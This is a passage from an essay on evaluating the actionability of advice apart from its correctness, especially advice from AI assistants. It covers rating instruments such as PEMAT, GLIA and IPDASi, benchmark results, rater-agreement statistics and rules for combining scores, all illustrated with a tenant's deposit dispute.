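Agreement between the three raters was modest. Molich and colleagues counted a rating as agreed if the highest and lowest scores were no more than a point apart. In a trial on 27 other comments, the raters agreed on 56% of usefulness ratings and 52% of usability ratings. After they discussed their differences and refined the scales, agreement rose to 89%. But their initial agreement on the 84 new comments was only 52%, so the practice seems to have helped little with comments they hadn't discussed. Three further rounds of discussion raised agreement to 79%. All three raters gave exactly the same score in 5% of cases for usefulness and 19% for usability.

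Molich and colleagues didn't correct for chance. Three people picking scores at random from a five-point scale would all be within a point of each other 23% of the time (29 of the 125 possible combinations). The initial 52% is clearly higher, but far too low for one rater's score to substitute for another's.

The raters traced many of their mistakes to oversights or to letting the usefulness score influence the usability score (a halo effect). They also struggled with 12 comments that only implied a change, such as a complaint that a room type "is unexplained", and in several cases could not agree whether the comment contained a recommendation. PEMAT's raters had similar trouble judging whether a material identifies any action (item 20).

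The two scales also overlap at the bottom, because a recommendation too vague to understand gets a 1 for both usefulness and usability. The raters therefore counted extreme vagueness twice. The usefulness scores are expert opinion, since nobody built the proposed changes and tested them with guests. The website's developers weren't available to judge whether they could act on the recommendations.

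### What to do and when to do it

In *The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)*, Shiffman, Dixon and colleagues (2005) present a checklist that writers of clinical guidelines can use to find obstacles to carrying out a guideline before it reaches doctors. They consider it critical that a recommendation be executable, meaning it is clear exactly what to do, and decidable, meaning it is clear exactly when to do it. A recommendation can have the first quality without the second, and if it lacks either, different doctors may well carry it out in different ways.

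To apply the two tests, raters rewrite each recommendation as a condition and an action. The same method works for advice to the tenant:

| Advice | Decidable? | Executable? |
|---|---|---|
| If your landlord hasn't paid by 24 April, file a claim in small-claims court. | Yes | Yes |
| If your landlord hasn't paid by 24 April, take appropriate action. | Yes | No |
| If your landlord is being unreasonable, file a claim in small-claims court. | No | Yes |

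Shiffman and colleagues found ambiguous wording in a draft guideline on fluid in children's ears. The draft recommended that doctors document certain physical findings during the "initial assessment" of the child. The action was clear, but a doctor who sees a child repeatedly might not know which visit counts as initial. The draft also later called for the same findings at every visit. The revision changed the wording to "at each assessment" and clarified "when necessary" and "individualized management".

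Some recommendations are clear about when to act or about what to do, but not both. *Improving the adaptability of WHO evidence-informed guidelines for nutrition actions* reports results from an electronic version of GLIA for eight recommendations. Three passed on both qualities, two failed on both, two were clear only about when to act, and one was clear only about what to do.

GLIA has 31 items in ten dimensions. Seven items concern the guideline as a whole, and raters apply the other 24 to each recommendation. *The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology guideline*, which applies the tool to 36 recommendations on endometriosis, lists three items for decidability and two for executability. The other dimensions include whether a recommendation appears valid, whether its outcomes are measurable and how it would affect the way doctors work.

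Raters answer yes, no, not applicable or unsure, and record every "no" as a barrier with a short explanation. They don't calculate a total score. Shiffman and colleagues tried simple numerical scoring and abandoned it because the items weren't equally important. PEMAT has this weakness, since a missing picture lowers the score as much as a missing action.

The evidence for GLIA is promising but limited. Shiffman and colleagues chose three recommendations that they expected to be easy, intermediate and hard to implement. Two groups of experts, 21 people in all, discussed the recommendations and ranked them in that order, and GLIA's results were consistent with the ranking. However, three recommendations chosen for their differences make an easy test, and experts who reach a consensus through discussion are not independent raters.

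Not every rater noticed every barrier in the draft guideline about children's ears, but at least two noticed each one, and the raters soon reached consensus. That is encouraging, but it isn't a chance-corrected measure of agreement. The process is also slow, as one person can take several hours to rate a guideline with 15 recommendations, before the team discusses any differences.

### Choices and tradeoffs

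GLIA starts from a recommendation somebody has already chosen, whereas patient decision aids are for cases where the patient still has to choose, for example between surgery and drugs. These leaflets, videos or websites set out the options and help patients work out what matters to them. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) began as a checklist that 122 researchers, practitioners, patients and policymakers from 14 countries had voted on. Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues turned it into a scored instrument, IPDASi, in *Assessing the Quality of Decision Support Technologies* (2009).

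IPDASi has 47 items in ten dimensions. Raters score each item on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and then convert the scores to a range from 0 to 100. There is also a short form with 19 items. Four of them cover choices and tradeoffs directly:

- the options available
- their positive features
- their negative features
- whether the comparison is fair

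Three more items deal with probabilities: how often each outcome happens, whether the reader can compare the figures across options, and which group of people the figures describe (the reference class). The reference class matters outside medicine too. If an assistant told the tenant that 80% of claims succeed, the figure would be little use unless the tenant knew whether it covered all small-claims cases or only disputes over deposits. Another item covers what matters to the reader. A tenant who needs the money for next month's rent may care more about speed than about the court fee.

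In the reliability study, eight trained raters scored 30 decision aids, with two raters for each. The intraclass correlation for the overall score was 0.80. A value near 1 means that nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between the aids rather than between the raters, so this result is good. Individual scores were still imprecise. An aid that scored 62, for instance, had a 95% interval from about 55 to 69, even with two raters and a correction for how strict each was.

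The 0.80 also doesn't show that raters agreed about choices and tradeoffs. The overall score includes many other things, such as how the developers made the aid, what evidence they cited and who paid for it. Each dimension counts equally in the weighted score, so two items on disclosure count as much as eight on information about the options. Raters could agree well on the total because they agreed about funding and citations, which are fairly easy to check.

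A decision aid can also score well overall while presenting a tradeoff incompletely. The aid in *Development of a Web-Based Multimedia Patient Decision Aid for Rheumatoid Arthritis* (2026) scored 83.3 out of 100 on IPDASi, but it gave outcome probabilities without stating the reference class or formally indicating how uncertain they were.

Elwyn and colleagues designed IPDASi to assess the decision aid itself, not how clinicians use it with patients. To score the conversation, researchers can use the OPTION scale. Observers rate recorded consultations on, among other things, whether the clinician lists the options and explains the pros and cons of each. These ratings depend on the whole consultation, including how the clinician responds to the patient, so observers who agree well on recordings might not agree as well on a single written answer. OPTION may be a better model for scoring a long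 exchange in which the assistant finds out what the user wants before setting out the choices.

### What the instruments cover

In the table, "conditions" means when or in what circumstances the user should take a step. "Partly" means raters would give some credit for the component but have no item that fully covers it.

| Instrument | Steps | Scripts | Conditions | Choices | Tradeoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
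| PEMAT actionability scale | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| CDC Clear Communication Index | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Molich and colleagues' usability scale | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| GLIA | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| IPDASi | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OPTION | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these instruments covers both steps and choices well, because they were made for different purposes. PEMAT, GLIA and the usability scale cover steps because they are for advice with a settled course of action, while IPDASi and OPTION cover choices because they are for decisions that are still open. IPDASi's short form includes next steps, but only for aids about tests and screening. The specific answer to the tenant contains both a step, sending the letter now, and a later choice between mediation and court. An evaluator who used only one of these instruments would miss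 part of what makes that answer actionable.

None of the six has an item for scripts. Molich and colleagues came closest when they marked down the team that recommended a clearer name for a room type without proposing one. The gap matters most for the problems that interested Argyris, in which the user has to say something awkward to another person and much of the difficulty is in the wording. PEMAT's item on tangible tools doesn't fill the gap, because a blank checklist would earn the same point as the tenant's letter.

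## Is actionability really separate from correctness?

Someone who says that actionability is separate from correctness could mean any of three things:

- The two words differ in meaning, so an answer can have either quality without the other.
- The two qualities vary independently in the answers that assistants really give.
- Raters can tell them apart when they score.

An evaluator needs all three to be true. If the meanings of actionability and correctness overlapped, two scores would partly count the same thing twice. If real answers were always strong on both or weak on both, a second score would add no information. If raters couldn't tell the two qualities apart, the second score would repeat the first with some noise.

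### Four answers to the deposit question

The tenant's deposit is enough to show that the meanings differ. Suppose that an assistant sometimes gives the landlord's 30-day limit as 14 days:

| | Concrete | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | A letter saying "The law gave you 30 days, until 31 March", followed by the costs of mediation and court | "Landlords have 30 days to return a deposit. You may have legal options." |
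| **Incorrect** | The same letter, saying "The law gave you 14 days, until 15 March" | "Landlords have 14 days to return a deposit. You may have legal options." |

The tenant can act equally well on either letter, because both contain the wording to send and the date by which to expect a reply. The letters should get the same actionability score even though one misstates the law. Advice can be only actionable, only correct, both, or neither, so neither quality implies the other.

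On 10 April the mistake isn't very serious because the deposit is overdue under either limit, though the landlord could use the error to dismiss the letter. If the tenant had asked on 20 March, the letter would have accused the landlord of being late when there were still 11 days left to pay. The instructions are equally clear on both dates, but following them would have done more harm on 20 March.

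The grid doesn't show how often each kind of answer occurs. In practice, there is reason to expect more actionable answers to be correct less often, because concrete answers make more claims. The specific answer to the tenant contains about eight facts that could be wrong, including the court fee and how long mediation takes. If each were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would be right only 66% of the time, compared with 95% for the general answer, which contains one such fact. So if an evaluator found that concrete answers had lower correctness scores, the reason might be that they contain more mistakes, rather than that raters confused the two qualities.

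### Should the definition of actionability include accuracy?

Many definitions of actionability, including PEMAT's, leave out accuracy. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's criteria for evaluating legal answers include "Actionable Steps", which a rater can score without judging accuracy. An answer meets this criterion if it sets out "clear tasks that a person can do". False deadlines fall under a separate criterion on misrepresenting procedure. Evaluators of scientific peer review make similar distinctions. In *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a comment's actionability depends partly on whether it explicitly states what to change. In *RbtAct* (2026), experts rate a review's actionability separately from its groundedness, which is whether the reviewed paper supports what the review says.

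Scoring criteria don't always separate actionability from correctness completely. The Stanford list also has a criterion called "Not Generic", which mentions actionability but belongs to the group on accuracy and robustness. The totals for both groups would therefore include some actionability.

Other definitions of actionability require accuracy. In automated fact-checking, an explanation of why a claim is false counts as actionable if it corrects the errors and cites reliable sources. *FinGrAct* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2025) gives an explanation up to two points for identifying the errors, up to two for correcting them and up to two for links that work, are relevant and support the corrections. If the false claim were that landlords have 14 days, an actionable explanation would give the 30-day limit and link to the law. Requiring accuracy makes sense here because the reader's only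 task is to replace a false belief with a true one. Argyris also required accuracy, since he wanted advice to produce the result it promised.

Some instructions fall between the two. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), an LLM judge scores actionability by whether an answer gives enough concrete guidance to act on, but may credit additional content only if it is correct. A judge following those instructions might deduct actionability points for the 14-day letter. An evaluator who saw only the score couldn't tell whether the letter was missing or wrong.

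The same problem can arise when the definitions are separate but the individual criteria aren't. In PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues define "Practical Utility" as concrete guidance such as next steps and checklists, and put deadlines and formal requirements under "Procedural Correctness". But in a sample finance task, one Practical Utility criterion requires the answer to give the correct order in which to use different kinds of prearranged borrowing. An answer that clearly sets out the wrong order would fail it. Models did better on practical utility than on correctness, but the two scores don't measure fully separate qualities.

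A serious objection to leaving accuracy out is that nobody can use a step that doesn't work. It seems perverse to call a letter "actionable" if it cites a law that doesn't exist, and the tenant may be worse off with that letter than with none.

An answer can be easy to follow and still wrong, so a high actionability score shouldn't be treated as a recommendation. That isn't a good reason to merge the scores, though, because separate scores show how to fix each answer. The 14-day letter needs a factual correction, while the correct general answer needs a next step. A merged score would hide that difference. It would also hide the most dangerous answers, which are those that people can easily follow to a bad result, as with the letter, where the tenant can't tell from reading it that the limit is false.

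The objection is harder to answer when a mistake makes the step impossible. Suppose an answer tells the tenant to download a claim form from a web page that doesn't exist. The tenant knows what to do next but can't do it. If we judge actionability by what a reader can tell from the answer, this is a failure of correctness, whereas naming the form without saying where to find it would be a failure of actionability. Raters are likely to confuse the two cases unless someone has written the distinction down, since the tenant ends up without a form in both.

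### Do the two qualities come apart in what models write?

In an early test, language models wrote household plans that people judged correct but that a computer could rarely carry out. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked models for plans for 88 tasks and ran them in VirtualHome, a simulated home. A plan was executable if the simulator could interpret every step and the steps were possible in that order, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Ten people judged correctness by whether the steps would complete the task. Huang and colleagues used both measures because a program that only wanders around the house is executable but achieves nothing, and correct instructions in ordinary language may be too loose for the simulator.

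| Source of the plans | Correct, according to people | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | 78% | 8% |
| GPT-3 with translated steps | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-2, largest version | 29% | 39% |
| People | 70% | 100% |

The simulator couldn't interpret phrases such as "microwave the chocolate milk", so Huang and colleagues used a second model to replace each step with the most similar of 47,522 permitted steps before GPT-3 wrote the next one. They also gave GPT-3 an example plan for a similar task. With these changes, far more plans were executable, but people judged fewer plans correct, partly because the translation handled compound instructions badly and some plans stopped too early. The 12-point fall in correctness is uncertain because it is only slightly larger than its standard error. Codex, another model, showed a similar fall.

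GPT-2's plans had the opposite fault. Most of its executable plans simply repeated the example in the prompt, which was for a different task.

These models are long obsolete, and an executable plan is not quite the same as an actionable one. Most people know how to microwave milk, so GPT-3's original plans might have been actionable for a human reader. Still, the experiment shows that actionability depends on who has to act. "File a claim in small-claims court" may be one step for a lawyer and half a dozen for a tenant who has never seen the form.

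*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing an apartment. For each task, the model had to decide whether to act, ask a question or relax a requirement, and then supply the details. For instance, if no apartment fitted both the budget and the commute, the right decision was to relax a requirement, and the model then had to propose the smallest permitted change and name an apartment that would fit. Exact solvers worked out the right decisions, and fixed programs checked the details.

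Over 4,320 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, but only 50.8% of its responses also passed the check on details. Much of this gap came from a mismatch between what the prompts requested and what the programs checked, so it overstates how often the model knew what kind of step to take but couldn't say how to take it. GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to relax a requirement in all 720 cases that called for it, but every one of those responses failed because it left the required action field out or empty. Some of them gave the action in another field, and the prompts hadn't consistently specified where it belonged. These failures account for about two-fifths of the gap.

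When Li and colleagues spelled out the required content for 2,160 of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 94.6% of the time and gave a fully correct response 94.4% of the time. The gap between these rates disappeared for Gemini 3.1 Pro and shrank from 54 points to about three for Claude 5 Sonnet. Explicit instructions didn't prevent every mismatch, however. In a follow-up test, the checking program rejected 501 of Gemini's 540 first responses because they had code-formatting marks around them.

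Evaluators of advice could easily make the same mistake. If a rubric requires a script, a strict rater might fail an answer that gives the tenant the right words in an ordinary paragraph rather than a letter. Li and colleagues' test also can't show that the two qualities vary independently, because a response needed both the right decision and an acceptable action to pass in full. It shows only that a right decision doesn't guarantee a usable next step.

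Concrete but wrong advice is easy to find. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security. The average score was 82%, but 14% of responses scored below 65%. Some models explained how to put a file in an encrypted vault without warning that the original copy would stay on the device. Most explained how to remove spyware without mentioning that removing it suddenly could provoke an abuser to violence. A user could easily follow either set of instructions.

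The evidence about advice that is correct but too general is less systematic. In Georgia Appleseed's *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*, an attorney reviewed chatbots' answers to parents with legal problems involving schools. The parents needed to know the timelines for local hearings and whom to contact, but the chatbots rarely cited Georgia law or named local legal aid organisations. The attorney's most common comment was that the chatbot should have told the parent to seek legal help. The review was informal and doesn't show how many of the answers were otherwise correct.

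Purely general answers may be becoming rarer. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, studied answers in which reassurance takes the place of help. In one example, someone who has just lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. The raters imagined deleting every purely supportive sentence and judged whether the rest was still a complete reply. In scenarios designed to provoke the fault, what remained was thin or nearly empty in 23.6% of responses from three small open-weight models, but in only 2.6% of responses from seven leading models. The rate was 17.0% for GPT-4o and zero for the newer GPT-5.4. If most new models' answers are concrete, correctness may account for more of the difference between those answers. But these scenarios test only one way of being unhelpful, and an answer without reassurance can still be vague.

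### Testing whether raters can tell them apart

Ariel and Laban also ran a test that evaluators could adapt for actionability and correctness. They wanted to know whether empty reassurance was just a form of sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. They varied the complexity of the task and the social pressure on the model separately. More pressure raised the rate of sycophancy by 49 to 66 percentage points but changed the rate of empty reassurance by at most 2.5 points. Two human raters then scored 80 responses to complex tasks with little pressure. They found 28 sycophantic responses and six that replaced help with reassurance, and only three responses were in both groups. Six is a small number, but there was little sign that the raters were scoring the same quality twice.

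Ariel and Laban didn't do this for correctness. They caution that a good score on their benchmark doesn't show that the advice is right.

The four deposit answers would make a suitable test. Each rater would score only one letter, so nobody could compare them and notice the changed limit. The evaluator would tell half the raters the actual law. If these informed raters gave the 14-day letter a lower correctness score than the correct letter but the same actionability score, they could judge the two qualities separately. If they also gave it a lower actionability score, their knowledge of the error would have affected both scores. The uninformed raters are needed for comparison because a mistake can't influence people who don't notice it.

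The halo effect in Molich and colleagues' usability study gives reason to expect that ratings of correctness and actionability will have some influence on each other, although the teams' averages on that study's two scales were only weakly correlated. So raters may not separate the two qualities perfectly, but they can do it well enough to find answers that are strong on one and weak on the other.

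### What current benchmarks score

Most benchmarks for assistants' advice don't report a score for actionability. HealthBench, for example, is a large set of health conversations with 48,562 criteria. According to *Medmarks* (2026), these cover accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. Some criteria concern next steps, such as whether to refer the user to emergency care, but their points count towards a broader category. A model could improve its completeness score by adding either background information or a next step, and the score wouldn't show which it had added.

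Legal benchmarks tend to focus on accuracy and legal authority. Vals AI (2025) compared four products on 200 legal research questions, giving 50% of the weight to accuracy, 40% to citing valid sources and 10% to "appropriateness". The case-analysis task in *PLawBench* (2026) divides the response into a conclusion, its basis in statute, the facts and the reasoning, with no section for what the client should do. These choices are reasonable for evaluating work that a lawyer will read, but a tenant can't be expected to turn a sound legal analysis into a letter.

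A few benchmarks come closer. PRBench has its Practical Utility category, and *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests research agents on everyday and work problems, separates factual accuracy from task success. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, advises its criteria writers to check whether a response deals with tradeoffs and proposes a way to reduce a risk rather than only predicting it. It also advises that at least 40% of the criteria concern proposed solutions. This advice covers much of what makes an answer actionable, but it applies to writing individual criteria and doesn't produce a separate score.

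HelpBench divides its criteria into factual ones, written for each question, and "delivery" ones, which cover qualities such as relevance, clarity and tone. Combining the two into one total can hide differences between models. GPT 5.0 had the best overall score and made the fewest statements that the experts counted as mistakes, but it met the fewest positive delivery criteria (82%) because it often buried the key details. Grok 4.20 met 91% of the positive delivery criteria but included the least of the factual information that the experts wanted (79%). Delivery is still not the same as actionability, because a reply can be brief, relevant and calm without containing a next step.

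Studies that compare AI advice with human advice often use broad ratings too. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 161 people with jobs such as teaching, coaching and human resources to rate advice on self-discipline from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and highly upvoted Reddit comments. Both models scored above the Reddit comments, and GPT-4o scored slightly above GPT-5 on nearly every item.

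The raters considered whether each reply was clear and thorough, supportive, tailored to the person, likely to be effective, and aimed more at pleasing than at being objective. They also said whether they would seek advice from the same source again. None of these items isolates actionability or correctness. A rater could judge a reply unlikely to be effective because its advice was vague or because it was bad. The results therefore can't show whether GPT-4o did better because it gave clearer steps, sounder advice or just a more pleasant reply.

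### Combining the two scores

An evaluator who has to rank assistants needs a way to combine the scores, and the choice can decide the ranking. The correct letter to the landlord would come first under any sensible rule, so suppose that the choice is between three weaker answers. One is the 14-day letter. Another is the general answer with the correct limit. The third is a shorter letter with the correct limit, which gives the wrong court fee and doesn't mention mediation. The scores below are invented, with each quality marked out of 10:

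| Answer | Correctness | Actionability | Sum | Product | Correctness of at least 7 required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day letter | 4 | 10 | **14** | 40 | Rejected |
| Shorter letter, wrong fee | 6 | 7 | 13 | **42** | Rejected |
| Correct general answer | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | **Accepted** |

A different answer wins under each rule. With a sum, the 14-day letter makes up for its false claim by being very clear. Vals AI, HelpBench and PRBench all use weighted sums. PRBench divides the total weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total of the positive weights. Criteria for undesirable content have negative weights, so an answer can lose points for a serious mistake. But it can also make up for missing facts by meeting other criteria. In PRBench's sample finance task, stating the correct formula for a bank's liquidity ratio is worth 10 points. An answer without the formula could more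 than recover them by meeting two of the practical utility criteria worth seven points each.

Multiplying the two scores makes it harder for one quality to compensate for the other, because a low score on either reduces the whole result. But it treats both weaknesses as equally bad. If raters score each quality from 1 to 5, a clear but completely wrong answer (5 × 1) gets the same result as a correct but useless one (1 × 5), even though only the wrong answer is likely to send the tenant to the landlord with a false claim.

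The last rule uses correctness as a gate, so an answer's actionability counts only if the answer is sufficiently correct. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict gate to questions about tenancy law in New South Wales. A response passes only if it meets every requirement for that question and contains no "hard failure", such as an unsupported deadline or amount. The 14-day letter would fail however well it was written.

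Liang and colleagues tested five versions of a system based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, adding safeguards at each stage. The share of correct answers rose only from 82.3% to 84.0%, while the share of responses that passed the gate rose from 58.7% to 82.3%. Two versions had the same accuracy, 83.7%, but pass rates of 72.0% and 78.0%. Measuring whether the conclusion is right can therefore miss mistakes in the details that a tenant would act on.

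However, a gate can reward vagueness, because an answer with no amounts can't contain a wrong one. This is how the general answer won in the table. Liang and colleagues count dangerous omissions as hard failures, but none of their three dimensions measures whether the tenant gets a clear next step. An evaluator who uses a gate for correctness could therefore also set a minimum for actionability. If both minimums were 7, none of the three answers in the table would pass, which seems right because the tenant shouldn't rely on any of them.

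### When greater concreteness helps

How strict the gate should be depends on what happens when people follow wrong advice. In a simple model, the expected value of an answer is:

V = p[qb − (1 − q)h]

Here p is the chance that the user acts on the answer, q is the chance that the recommended step is right, b is the benefit if it is right, and h is the harm if it is wrong. If the user does nothing, the value is zero. Assume that making an answer more concrete raises p and changes nothing else.

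Suppose that b = 10 and h = 40. The part in brackets is then 10q − 40(1 − q), or 50q − 40, which is positive only if q is above 0.8. The table shows what happens if greater concreteness doubles the chance that the user acts, from 0.3 to 0.6:

| Chance that the step is right (q) | Value if 30% of users act | Value if 60% of users act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −1.5 | −3.0 |

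Making advice more concrete multiplies whatever good or harm it already does, because more people follow it. If clearer wording doubles the number of people who follow a step, it doubles the benefit when the step is right 90% of the time, but doubles the damage when the step is right only 70% of the time.

In general, greater concreteness helps only if the probability that the advice is right is above h/(b + h). This threshold is low when mistakes do little harm. If a mistaken letter to the landlord would only embarrass the tenant, with h = 2, greater concreteness would help whenever q was above 0.17. For advice about doses of a dangerous drug, the harm could be hundreds of times the benefit, so the threshold would be close to 1. A single gate for all topics would be too strict for the letter or too lenient for the drug.

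The estimate of q also depends on what the evaluator counts as a mistake. The simplest version of Liang and colleagues' system gave accurate answers 82.3% of the time, just above the threshold of 0.8. But 20.7% of its responses contained a hard failure, so if the evaluator counted every other response as right, q would be 0.793, just below the threshold. The evaluator would conclude that more concrete answers would help tenants if q were 0.823 but hurt them if it were 0.793. The benefit and harm are invented, so the example can't show whether tenants should use this system.

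The model's main simplification is that concreteness doesn't affect q. If adding details also adds mistakes, some of the gain disappears. For example, if a general answer is right 95% of the time and 20% of users act on it, its value is 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5. If a concrete version is right 85% of the time and 60% of users act on it, its value is 0.6 × 2.5, which is also 1.5, so the average benefit is the same even though three times as many people act. However, users can check a stated 14-day limit more easily than a reference to "a legal time limit", and those who find the mistake in time will avoid the harm.

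Doing nothing can also lead to a loss. If the tenant's right to claim were about to expire, a tenant who got a vague answer and did nothing might lose the whole deposit. If inaction meant a loss of 10, acting would be better whenever q was above 0.6, even though acting would still lose on average until q reached 0.8.

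## How well do people agree when they score it?

Some of the most detailed evidence on how consistently people score actionability comes from scientific peer review, where authors have to work out from reviewers' criticisms what to change and how. *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (Sadallah, Baumgärtner et al., 2025) presents RevUtil, a dataset of 1,430 comments from reviews for computer science conferences. Three people scored each comment from 1 to 5 on actionability and three other criteria.

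### Two questions, five levels

To score actionability, a rater asks whether the comment states an action or only implies one, and whether the authors would know how to carry it out. The answers determine the score:

| Score | Is there an action? | Is it clear how to do it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | – | The paper's idea "is not new" |
| 2 | Implied | No | "It is not clear if this trend holds across different model architectures" |
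| 3 | Stated | No | "You should address the lack of technical novelty" |
| 4 | Implied | Yes | Other researchers compare their results with "very relevant baselines like X and Y" |
| 5 | Stated | Yes | "What will happen if you use the evaluation metric X instead of Y?" |

An implied but concrete action scores higher than a stated but vague one. Authors can often infer what a reviewer wants, but they can't do much with an action they don't know how to carry out. On this scale, the suggestion that the tenant speak to a tenants' organisation or a lawyer would probably get a 3, because it states an action but doesn't explain how to find either one or what to ask.

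Questions are harder to classify. The scoring guidelines give questions as an example of an implied action, but they also count a clarification question as explicit if it implies a direct action, which is why the question about metric X gets a 5. Two careful raters could easily apply these instructions differently.

To find raters, Sadallah and colleagues recruited 48 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. All were native English speakers who had a PhD in computing or were studying for one. Over three trial rounds, the researchers compared the recruits' scores with a reference set that two of the researchers had scored separately and then discussed. The two recruits who matched it best then scored the full dataset, along with the paper's main author.

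This is a sensible way to find careful raters, but it also favours people who read the scale as its designers do. The other 46 recruits would probably have agreed less.

### What the agreement figures show

Actionability had the highest weighted kappa of the four criteria:

| Criterion | Weighted kappa | All three scores the same | All three scores different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 0.61 | 31% | 16% |
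| Overall helpfulness | 0.51 | 21% | 22% |
| Verifiability (does the comment support its claims?) | 0.50 | 13% | 28% |
| Grounding and specificity (does it show what is wrong and where?) | 0.44 | 40% | 13% |

However, the raters gave identical scores more often on grounding and specificity, which had the lowest kappa. This is the kappa paradox again, since 72% of the comments on which at least two raters agreed got a 5 for grounding and specificity. The actionability scores were more spread out, with 61% at 5 and 15% at 1. Raters therefore separated strong comments from weak ones best on actionability, but they gave identical actionability scores less than a third of the time.

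The comparison with overall helpfulness is more convincing, because raters agreed more about actionability on all three measures. This may be partly because the definition of actionability lets a rater check whether a comment states an action, whereas the levels for helpfulness run from "barely" through "somewhat" to "mostly" helpful. Sadallah and colleagues examined cases where three raters each gave a different helpfulness score, and in most of them the three scores were adjacent.

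Two raters gave the comment "The architecture used for the experiments is not clearly explained" a high score for actionability, and the third gave it a low one. The reviewed paper's authors know their own architecture, so a rater might reason that they only have to describe it. Another rater might object that the comment doesn't identify what is missing. Sadallah and colleagues attribute such splits to different views of how much detail an actionable comment needs, and their definition of "concrete" doesn't settle how much is enough.

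Leaving out the comments that received three different scores raises kappa for actionability from 0.61 to 0.72. That increase isn't evidence of better scoring, since removing the worst disagreements would raise any group's agreement. Three raters who picked scores at random would give three different scores to 48% of the comments, and their kappa on the remaining 52% would be about 0.23 instead of about 0. Leaving out these comments makes sense for building training data, where each comment needs a majority score. But evaluators who score new answers can't skip the difficult ones, so 0.61 is the better guide to how well they would agree.

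### Why an earlier study found less agreement

*Peer Reviewing Revisited* (Bucur, Kuhn and Ceolin, 2019) tested agreement on a criterion that sounds similar to actionability. As part of the Linkflows project, the three researchers each sorted 450 review comments into "action needed", "suggestion" and "no action needed", and their agreement reached a kappa of only 0.37.

The lower figure probably comes from a different criterion. "Action needed" meant that the reviewer thought the authors had to respond. A request to try metric X is equally actionable whether the reviewer insists on it or only suggests it, so Bucur and colleagues had to judge how strongly the reviewer felt. The raters and the size of the texts don't explain the lower figure, since the raters had designed the categories themselves and each text covered a single point, much as in RevUtil.

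They also asked the reviewers to classify one of their own comments each, and eleven did. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match and random answers would score 0.67, the three researchers differed from the reviewers by 0.26, and a larger group of people from the same field differed from them by 0.29. The two groups differed from each other by only 0.17. Eleven comments are very few, but they suggest that readers can share an interpretation that the writer didn't intend.

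Much of the gap between 0.61 and 0.37 also comes from the statistics. Bucur and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters that, unlike RevUtil's weighted kappa, gives no credit for near misses. RevUtil's figures are detailed enough to put a ceiling on what its raters would have scored by that method. All three agreed on 31% of comments and exactly two agreed on another 53%, so any two raters matched on about 49% (31% plus a third of 53%). With five levels, chance agreement in Fleiss' kappa can't be lower than 20%, which gives at most:

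(0.49 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.36

The true figure would be lower, because the scores bunch at 5. So without credit for near misses, RevUtil's raters agreed no more than those in Linkflows, though they had five options rather than three. A weighted kappa of 0.61 means that raters can place a comment roughly on the scale, but not that they can agree on its exact level.

A much smaller study of feedback on rock climbing, *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026), had a similar result. Two of the researchers scored 14 pieces of feedback for actionability and reached a weighted kappa of 0.60. They disagreed on three pieces, each time by one point. But they had left out feedback that only praised the climber, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on whether a text contains any advice at all, which was the hardest judgement for PEMAT's original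 raters.

Linkflows also included a scale from 1 to 5 for a comment's "impact" on the quality of the paper, but didn't define the levels in between. Agreement on this scale was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.03. Bucur and colleagues blame the missing definitions and the larger number of options.

### Whole answers or single sentences?

If a long answer contains both clear and vague advice, scoring it in smaller pieces might make raters more consistent. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CQA-EVAL* on 300 answers to patients' questions. Doctors wrote a third of the answers, and two older language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, wrote the rest. Six physicians rated the answers, with three assigned to each. They rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, for up to six sentences.

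| Criterion | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of handling the sentence ratings. Bologna and colleagues suggest that correctness is suited to rating one sentence at a time because a physician can check each fact separately, while relevance depends on how the sentences fit together. Agreement about risks was low with both methods, perhaps because raters had to think of warnings that the answer should have contained.

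The study didn't score actionability, which probably shares something with all three criteria. "I'd send this letter today" is a clear step, but a rater who sees only that sentence can't tell whether the answer leaves out the free mediation service or the court fee. Scoring smaller units might therefore help raters agree on whether a step is clear, but not on whether the user has all the choices.

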